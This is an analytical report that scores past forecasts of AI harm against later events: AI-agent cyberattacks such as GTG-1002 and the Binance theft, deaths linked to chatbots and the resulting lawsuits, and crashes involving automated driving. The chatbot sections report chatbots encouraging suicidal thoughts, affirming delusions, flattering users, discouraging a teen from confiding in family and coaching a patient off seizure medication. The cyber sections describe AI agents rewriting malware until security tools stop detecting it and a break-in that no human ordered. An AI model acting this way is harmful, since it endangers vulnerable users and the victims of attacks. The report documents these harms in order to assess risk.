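Had the two Metaculus questions run to the end of 2025, GTG-1002 would probably have resolved the LLM question Yes. An LLM that did most of the work was surely used in an important way. The doubtful word is "major", because Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions and put no figure on the damage. (It would be unfair to carry the 0.4% over to this longer question, since forecasters reached that number when the original had almost no time left.)

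The infrastructure question would still have resolved No, because the campaign was espionage and the known harm is stolen information. For the same reason, GTG-1002 falls far short of the general disaster thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion, and Metaculus would exclude it as misuse even if it met them.

The NCSC's forecasts were more accurate, with one clear miss. It correctly predicted that advanced uses would not arrive before 2025 and that AI would mostly speed up existing methods. But it expected AI to give capable states minimal help in moving through networks before early 2026. If Anthropic's account is correct, Claude was already moving through networks for GTG-1002 by September 2025. The May 2025 forecast closely matches the campaign, in which skilled people supervised a partly automated attack.

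### From extortion to mass data theft

Criminals were using the same agent before GTG-1002 became public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large-scale extortion operation run with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's later comparison, the criminal got in through compromised remote-access connections and directed the work much more closely than GTG-1002's operators did. The August report also describes a seller of AI-generated ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) who had only basic coding skills. The NCSC had expected AI to help novices, but it had also expected capable groups to be the ones selling AI-enabled tools.

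By 2026 the thefts were larger. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. The group stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

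Anthropic also disrupted criminals whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish them:

- At a technology provider they took over a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put the material on a public website to force a ransom.
- At an airline they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.
- Through one software company they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
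- Through another they took data from thousands of customer organisations.

These figures are counts of records and organisations, and there is no sound way to convert them into dollar losses, because a stolen passenger record may cost its owner nothing or lead to an expensive fraud years later.

Other cases involve money more directly, but the losses are still unclear. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that the gang attacked more than 400 Latin American institutions, including banks and payment apps, and got into customers' accounts. The article relies on research by one security startup, Straiker, and gives no total for the losses. India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, has warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments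 at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators. These breaches were far less severe than the billion-dollar disaster in the Metaculus question, but forecasters had no such cases to consider two years earlier.

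### The Binance theft

One theft in 2026 easily passed a billion-dollar threshold. On 29 October, hackers took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the biggest theft in the history of cryptocurrency, according to *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026).

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first report on the incident. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered installation file while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding exercise that infected his machine. On 20 October they used that machine and one of Binance's internal AI tools to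 take control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they used a permission on one of those computers to reach the systems that authorise transfers.

Other companies helped Binance freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion missing. Roberts gives a net loss of $3.8 billion, based on an earlier, smaller figure for the frozen funds. Both amounts are well over $1 billion.

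It's much less clear that AI caused the theft. Roberts wrote that there was no evidence AI agents had directly carried it out, although he suspected from its speed that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. He was writing on 2 November, a day before Binance disclosed that its internal AI tool had played a part. That tool belonged to the victim, and the hackers seem to have used it much as they might have used any internal system with too much access. They had spent months on the operation and might well have found another way in. Binance hasn't shown that the theft wouldn't have happened without the tool, and Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) stresses that the findings are preliminary.

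The main forecasts would probably exclude the theft whatever the investigation finds. Metaculus' disaster questions leave out misuse, and Manifold's yearly question leaves out events in which AI was only a tool. The infrastructure question had already closed. It also required people to blame an AI cyberattack, but the FBI blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility.

### Whether attacks really increased

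The Binance theft happened in what security firms now call "Black October". The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 firms that investigate break-ins, insure against them or sell related technology. Most reported sharp rises in October, many of them between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, had to turn away as many victims on 29 October as it did from January to June.

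Some firms saw no such surge. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in October 2025. Rapid7 had 41% more, but the number of severe ones stayed level, and one of its vice-presidents was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Firms that sell protection also stand to gain from alarming figures, and some of the extra calls for help could have come from customers who had read about the other attacks. Even so, the increases at most firms are too large to dismiss. The survey doesn't show how much of them was due to AI, because it counted incidents whether or not anyone had found evidence of AI.

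*AI Hacking Incidents* does look for that evidence. It counted 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 by 17 November. AI did attack work itself in 13 of the 80 (16%) and 79 of the 177 (45%). The rise in this share is more informative than the rise in the total, since wider press attention would raise the total even without more attacks. The share could still be misleading if reporters now prefer stories about autonomous agents.

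The evidence behind the list is also weaker than its labels suggest. The list grades 146 of the 289 attacks since 2023 as "confirmed", but a statement from the company that makes the model can be enough for that grade. Only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. Published cases are also a small selection. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

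### Are humans still in the loop?

The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 now looks less certain. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into a company's cloud systems and then used an AI coding chatbot to collect thousands of logins in under six hours. The collection was largely automated, but a person had written the prompt and instructions. Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets.

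By November, Google had found at least one case in which AI turned a newly released software patch into a working attack without human intervention, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). That is a single stage of an attack, so it doesn't contradict the NCSC's forecast. It supports the agency's expectation that the time from disclosure to exploitation would keep shrinking, since attackers can now exploit a disclosed flaw within hours.

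The word "skilled" may be the weakest part of the forecast. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about an open-source attack framework that criminals had used since at least August, warning that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. If that's right, a human is still in the loop but need not be an expert. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits the forecast even less well because no human ordered it, although the NCSC was writing about people who set out to attack.

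The NCSC issued a stronger warning in early November 2026, saying it was "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The forecast sets no minimum for damage, so a failed or trivial attack might fulfil it. Richard Horne, who runs the agency, thinks the danger is that attackers can now find and exploit old, neglected weaknesses on an enormous scale. He still holds that AI has not created new ways to attack.

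### Cybercrime losses

The FBI's yearly total of reported losses from cyber-enabled crime of all kinds rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or about 27% a year. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the institute asked experts to forecast the total under slow and under rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with what the total would be if it kept growing by 27% a year.

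| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth of 2022–2025 continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for losses in 2031 is well below where they would be if the trend continued. It implies growth of about 22% a year from 2025, compared with 14% if progress is slow. Perhaps the experts expected defences to improve, or thought the growth since 2022 was unusually fast and bound to slow down. They also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI favours attackers, because old systems and human habits are hard to change.

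The $6 billion gap for 2026 is a little strange, because nearly half the year had passed when the experts answered, and AI progress in the remaining months could hardly make that much difference. Some experts may have treated a bad 2026 as a sign that progress was already rapid.

None of these totals can be attributed to AI. The FBI's figure covers crimes committed with and without it, and the victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The figure also depends on how many victims report crimes, so it can rise when people become more willing to report. It has doubled since 2022 as chatbots spread, but that timing is weak evidence that chatbots caused the extra $10.7 billion.

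The gap between LEAP's two scenarios is closer to an estimate of AI's effect. For 2031 it is $24 billion, or 52% of the total under slow progress. But criminals would have capable AI assistants even in the slow scenario, so the gap reflects only the additional effect of faster progress. It is also a forecast based on expert opinion.

A single crime can also distort a yearly total. The Binance theft equals about 30% of the FBI's figure for 2025. If the FBI includes it in the 2026 total, it could raise that total from the slow-progress forecast of $25 billion to the rapid-progress forecast of $31 billion.

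## Deaths linked to chatbots

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longtime critic of LLMs, made one of the few forecasts of AI harm that named both a kind of event and a year. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, he wrote that the first death by chatbot "may well" come in 2023. The forecast was part of a list of predictions that WIRED magazine published that December. He imagined that a chatbot might encourage a user to commit murder, or that a user might die by suicide after becoming attached to one, and he expected that nobody would be able to prove the chatbot was the cause. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus later described the forecast a little more firmly than he had made it, as a prediction that "we would see" such a death that year.

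(In the United States and Canada, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

### The Belgian case

A case that fitted the prediction appeared about three months after WIRED published it. In late March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, which gave a widow's anonymous account of her husband's suicide. The husband was in his thirties and had two young children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and for six weeks he talked intensively with Eliza, a chatbot on an app made by Chai Research. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive if not for those conversations.

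According to The Markup (2023), La Libre's reporters reviewed the chat logs, in which the man came to believe that AI could solve the climate crisis and the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. His troubles began before the chats, though, and The Brussels Times dates the first signs to about two years earlier. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company added a safety message beneath risky conversations.

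The man's psychiatrist or psychologist also thought the chatbot was partly responsible, but Marcus (2023) wrote that nobody could fully establish causality and that the man was clearly already vulnerable. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), however, classes the death as a direct result of the chatbot.

A death becomes publicly tied to a chatbot once someone credible makes the connection in public, as the man's widow did. The logs show that the chatbot responded very badly to a man in danger, but they can't establish whether he would still have died if it had responded well or if he had never installed the app.

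A death can also be publicly linked to a chatbot years after it happens. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide in November 2023 after long exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, but her family did not sue until 2025. Without the Belgian report, a strict judge in January 2024 might have marked Marcus's prediction wrong, even though the girl's death, which would later fit it, had already happened.

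### Character.AI and the first important ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, accusing the company of marketing a dangerous and untested product without adequate safeguards. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected that argument in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

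Her ruling mattered for later cases because she treated the chatbot as a product, and American law makes it easier to sue over a defective product than over a bad service. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she reasoned that Garcia was complaining about specific design features. She left the free speech question open, saying only that she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected.

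None of this decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so no jury will weigh the evidence.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

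OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It argued in court that any cause lay at least partly in his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those responses show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but they also suggest that it kept detecting the danger as the conversation went on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in very long conversations.

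In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had reportedly affirmed these delusions. Adams was not the one using the chatbot, so her death resembles the murder that Marcus had imagined in 2022. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled on which court should hear one of the resulting suits, deciding that OpenAI must defend it in federal court despite a similar case in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

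Two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, and three concern users who survived. The plaintiffs say OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and designed it to agree with and flatter its users. They say this strengthened delusions and suicidal thinking in people who were already unwell. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings, and has described ChatGPT in the litigation as a "software based service". If the courts accept that description, the product liability claims could fail, but the plaintiffs also allege negligence, which doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a product.

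A San Francisco judge had agreed by early February 2026 to group twelve of the California cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) wrongly calls all twelve wrongful death suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' motion, which lists wrongful death claims in only five of the eight cases it discusses. Adam Raine's father and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed the grouping, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026), which also halted the cases until a trial judge took over. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* appeared on 1 December 2026.

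### Later cases

More suits followed throughout 2026, alleging increasingly varied roles for the chatbot. Some resemble the Raine case. The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died in the autumn of 2025, sued OpenAI in January, and a Canadian mother sued over her 24-year-old daughter's suicide in June, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports. Google faces a suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, whose father alleges that its Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion about rescuing a sentient AI wife. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. All these cases are unresolved.

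The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, is unusual because his family describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness. His parents say that ChatGPT led him over three months from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius to nihilism, and alerted nobody when he brought up suicide 23 days before he died (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). They also say that police investigators named these conversations as a contributing factor. So far only the family has made this claim, but if the investigators' report confirms it, it would be some of the strongest evidence in any of these cases, because an outside authority would have ruled out the most common alternative explanations. The family's lawyers filed the suit against OpenAI in San Francisco in October and expect it to join the grouped cases.

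The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. The medical examiner attributed her death in February 2026 to epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that she had used a discontinued model, GPT-4o, which the company withdrew from the app the day after she died. But-for causation looks easier to argue here than in any of the suicide cases, since stopping seizure medication is well known to be dangerous and the plan is in the logs. Her parents' lawyers would still have to show that she wouldn't have stopped taking the medication without the plan.

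Other cases concern people killed by ChatGPT users. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, victims' families sued OpenAI over the advice he allegedly received from ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked for dismissal again (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

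The deadliest event linked to a chatbot is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over violent content but had not told the police because it saw no credible, imminent plan. Michigan Public (2026) reports seven suits accusing OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of providing a defective chatbot. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), further suits filed in September also allege that public relations executives overruled the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities, and OpenAI disputes this. Because much of the complaint is about the decision by people at OpenAI not to alert the police, a win for the families would not necessarily mean that ChatGPT caused the shooting.

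State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. A court could agree without deciding what caused any particular death.

By the autumn of 2026, lawsuits, police statements and press reports had linked about 40 deaths to chatbots. Nearly half were homicides, and in several of those the only known link is that the suspect had asked a chatbot for information. No court appears to have ruled after a trial that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

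### How many users would die anyway

These cases come from an enormous population of users. About 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate, which is roughly 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the world rate and ChatGPT had no effect on them at all, the expected number would be

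800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year

or nearly 1,400 a week. The true figure depends on who the users are. With a rate of 5 per 100,000 it would be 40,000 a year, and with the American rate of about 14 it would be 112,000. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did much the same sum in a September 2025 interview and arrived at about 1,500 a week.

ChatGPT has so many users that hundreds of them probably die by suicide each week within days of using it. Many of them will have asked it about homework or recipes. A recent conversation with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death, and the content of the conversation matters far more.

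The lawsuits are weak evidence about ChatGPT's overall effect, because the known cases are compatible with either a small increase or a small decrease in its users' risk. By the same numbers, a 1% increase would mean about 720 additional deaths a year, far more than all the deaths that anyone has publicly linked to chatbots. Lawsuits also wouldn't capture the roughly 720 deaths a year that a 1% decrease would prevent.

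In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1.2 million of its 800 million users, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so both estimates could change a good deal depending on the method.

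The 1.2 million figure mostly reflects how common suicidal thinking is, rather than harm. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a year and over 1% report making a plan, so any service with 800 million users would reach many such people. Multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. Even if all of the roughly 1,400 users who die by suicide each week were among the 1.2 million, more than 99.8% of the people with such conversations would survive the week. This makes it hard for OpenAI to decide when to alert someone, as the Habib family says it should have done.

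OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its newest version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the results don't show what share of the 1.2 million received a bad response.

### What evidence could show an effect

The most direct approach would be to match chatbot use against death records and compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. If heavy use raised the risk of suicide by 20%, researchers would need to observe about 940 suicides across two groups of equal size to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At around 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, they would have to follow more than nine million people for a year. OpenAI has that many users, and a few national health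 systems have that many patients, but someone would have to link the chatbot records to the death records.

Even a large study could make harmless chatbots look dangerous, because people who are already lonely or suicidal may use them more. Sudden changes that users didn't choose would provide better evidence. Examples are OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026 and Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025. If suicides or emergency visits fell among the affected users but not among comparable people, earlier illness would be unlikely to explain the difference.

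The published studies are much smaller and don't measure deaths. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial run with OpenAI. Those who used the chatbot more became lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use.

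Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the clinical records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, a high-risk group. They found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. The real number is probably higher, since clinicians seldom ask about chatbots and don't always write down what they hear. Each case also rests on a clinician's judgment about one patient, without anyone to compare that patient with.

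A chatbot can also help, according to one randomized trial. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. Their depression improved more than that of the other participants, who were on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations for danger, a protection that ChatGPT's users don't have. Therabot's success is weak evidence about the effects of a general-purpose chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions.

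For now, the best evidence of harm is in the logs of individual conversations. These are most convincing when the chatbot first suggested an idea or plan, or discouraged someone from seeking available help. A civil jury needs to find only that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm, so a verdict against OpenAI could be reasonable in one case while the effect on 800 million users remains unknown.

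### Scoring the prediction

Marcus was right about the kind of event, the year, and the difficulty of proving causation. He gave no probability, so any Brier score depends on how "may well" is read. The score would be 0.16 if the phrase means 60% and 0.04 if it means 80%.

Marcus's correct prediction is weaker evidence for his view of chatbots than it looks, because a death was likely to be publicly linked to a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023). In a population of that size, about 9,000 people would die by suicide in a year even without chatbots, and sooner or later a relative would find a user's conversations and a reporter would write about them. However, Marcus made the prediction before ChatGPT existed, and the Belgian case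 involved a much smaller app.

He made no forecast of scale precise enough to grade. After the Belgian case he wrote that more such incidents would follow, perhaps "hundreds or thousands", but he set no deadline and didn't define an incident. The 40 or so linked deaths would fall short of hundreds, but there have surely been far more than thousands of harmful conversations.

A few researchers had warned of the danger before Marcus, but didn't say when it would happen. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) warned that people who see a chatbot as human might trust it too much and use it unsafely. Most forecasters who put numbers on AI harm focused on cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and other large disasters, although Eterevsky's examples on Manifold included mass suicide prompted by a chatbot. In the spring of 2023, even Marcus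 expected misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs to do more damage to society than bad medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots.

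## Deaths and injuries involving automated driving

A jury has held a carmaker partly responsible for a death involving its driving software, but no court appears to have ruled after a trial that a chatbot caused a death. In April 2019, a Tesla using the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said that no car of that time could have prevented the crash and that it would appeal.

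Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers class such systems as Level 2 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, meaning that they need no human supervision within certain limits of place and weather. Level 3 cars, which can ask a human to take over, are very rare, and Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Most of the known deaths involve Level 2 systems, while most forecasts were about driverless cars.

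### Promises of fleets and warnings of a backlash

Many of the promises about self-driving cars included dates. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He meant customers' cars, which a software update would turn into taxis. The number of cars was plausible, but Tesla lacked the software. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors planned to launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019, and John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides by about 2021.

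Forecasts of lives saved were less precise. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2015 that automated driving could cut American road accidents by up to 90% by mid-century. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared deploying automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion, RAND found that earlier deployment could prevent more harm.

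Others expected the public to turn against the technology. The psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan warned in 2017 that outsized reactions to crashes could slow or stall the adoption of self-driving cars. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driving sensors and software, argued the same year that society would not tolerate machines that killed as often as human drivers do, and that the death rate would have to fall about a thousandfold. These warnings had no deadlines or probabilities, so they cannot be given a Brier score. By October 2025, Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, was predicting that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi.

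### Deaths with a human at the wheel

US records of these deaths are incomplete. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or more advanced systems. The first Level 2 reports, which covered the ten months to May 2022, included 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas, according to TechYes. Only 98 of the reports gave the severity of injuries. Five of those crashes were fatal and six caused serious injuries, so at least five of the 392 crashes were fatal.

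Tesla's large share does not show that its system was more dangerous. NHTSA warns that carmakers differ widely in how much crash data they can collect. A Tesla can send its data to the company automatically, while another maker may never learn that its system was on when a car crashed. The reports also omit how many miles people drove with each system, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them.

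NHTSA opened a more detailed investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. (NHTSA uses "misuse" mostly to mean inattention, not intended harm.) Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add warnings and checks on drivers' attention, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. A strict reading of Metaculus' rule on human negligence would exclude most of these crashes, even though regulators blamed Autopilot's design for letting drivers' attention lapse.

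A crash in China in March 2025 shows how little time a driver may have to react. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, with its driver-assistance system on, when it reached a section closed for roadworks. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over. Roughly two seconds later, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three university students died. The driver was formally in charge throughout, but two seconds is hardly enough to understand the situation and avoid the barrier. The Chinese authorities responded within weeks by telling carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving.

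In other cases it's unclear whether the software did anything wrong. On 22 October 2026 a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police that the car had been in "full self-driving" mode (Tesla's more advanced system, which is still Level 2 in cars that customers drive). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), a preliminary police review of the car's video found that it was going about 70 mph when the man stepped into its path. The car braked and swerved but still hit him, as an alert human driver might easily have done, and a second vehicle then seems to have run him over.

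### Two crashes that closed robotaxi programmes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a human on board was supposed to supervise it. Uber stopped testing for months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The pedestrian survived, but the dragging was a clear malfunction and probably made her injuries worse.

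California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Officials accused the company of not telling them about the dragging, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. The chief executive resigned, about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. That money is hard to count as damage from the crash, because General Motors blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition, and much of the harm to Cruise's reputation came from how its managers had behaved.

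In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the two programmes. Their figures show that the crashes did little to hold back the rest of the industry. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix, which adjoins Tempe, where the Uber crash happened, rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, it rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

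### Fatal crashes involving Waymo

Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, none of them judged to be Waymo's fault, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Accounts of three deaths fit that description:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla caused a pile-up that included an empty Waymo. DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data* puts the Tesla's speed at about 98 mph.
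- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. Another driver then ran him over and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he fell into the path of a Waymo. The company told reporters that its car had already slowed to about 5 mph, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

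The fullest public account of the Tempe crash is Waymo's own report to the regulator, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces. Waymo's cars have cameras on all sides, so the company is probably well informed about what happened, but it also chooses which details to emphasise.

More cases may follow. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries and hurt two others. Police had not yet explained the cause at the time of the report. In July 2026, a woman in Los Angeles was critically injured in a crash that Waymo said began when a human driver hit a pedestrian pushing a cart and swerved into a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

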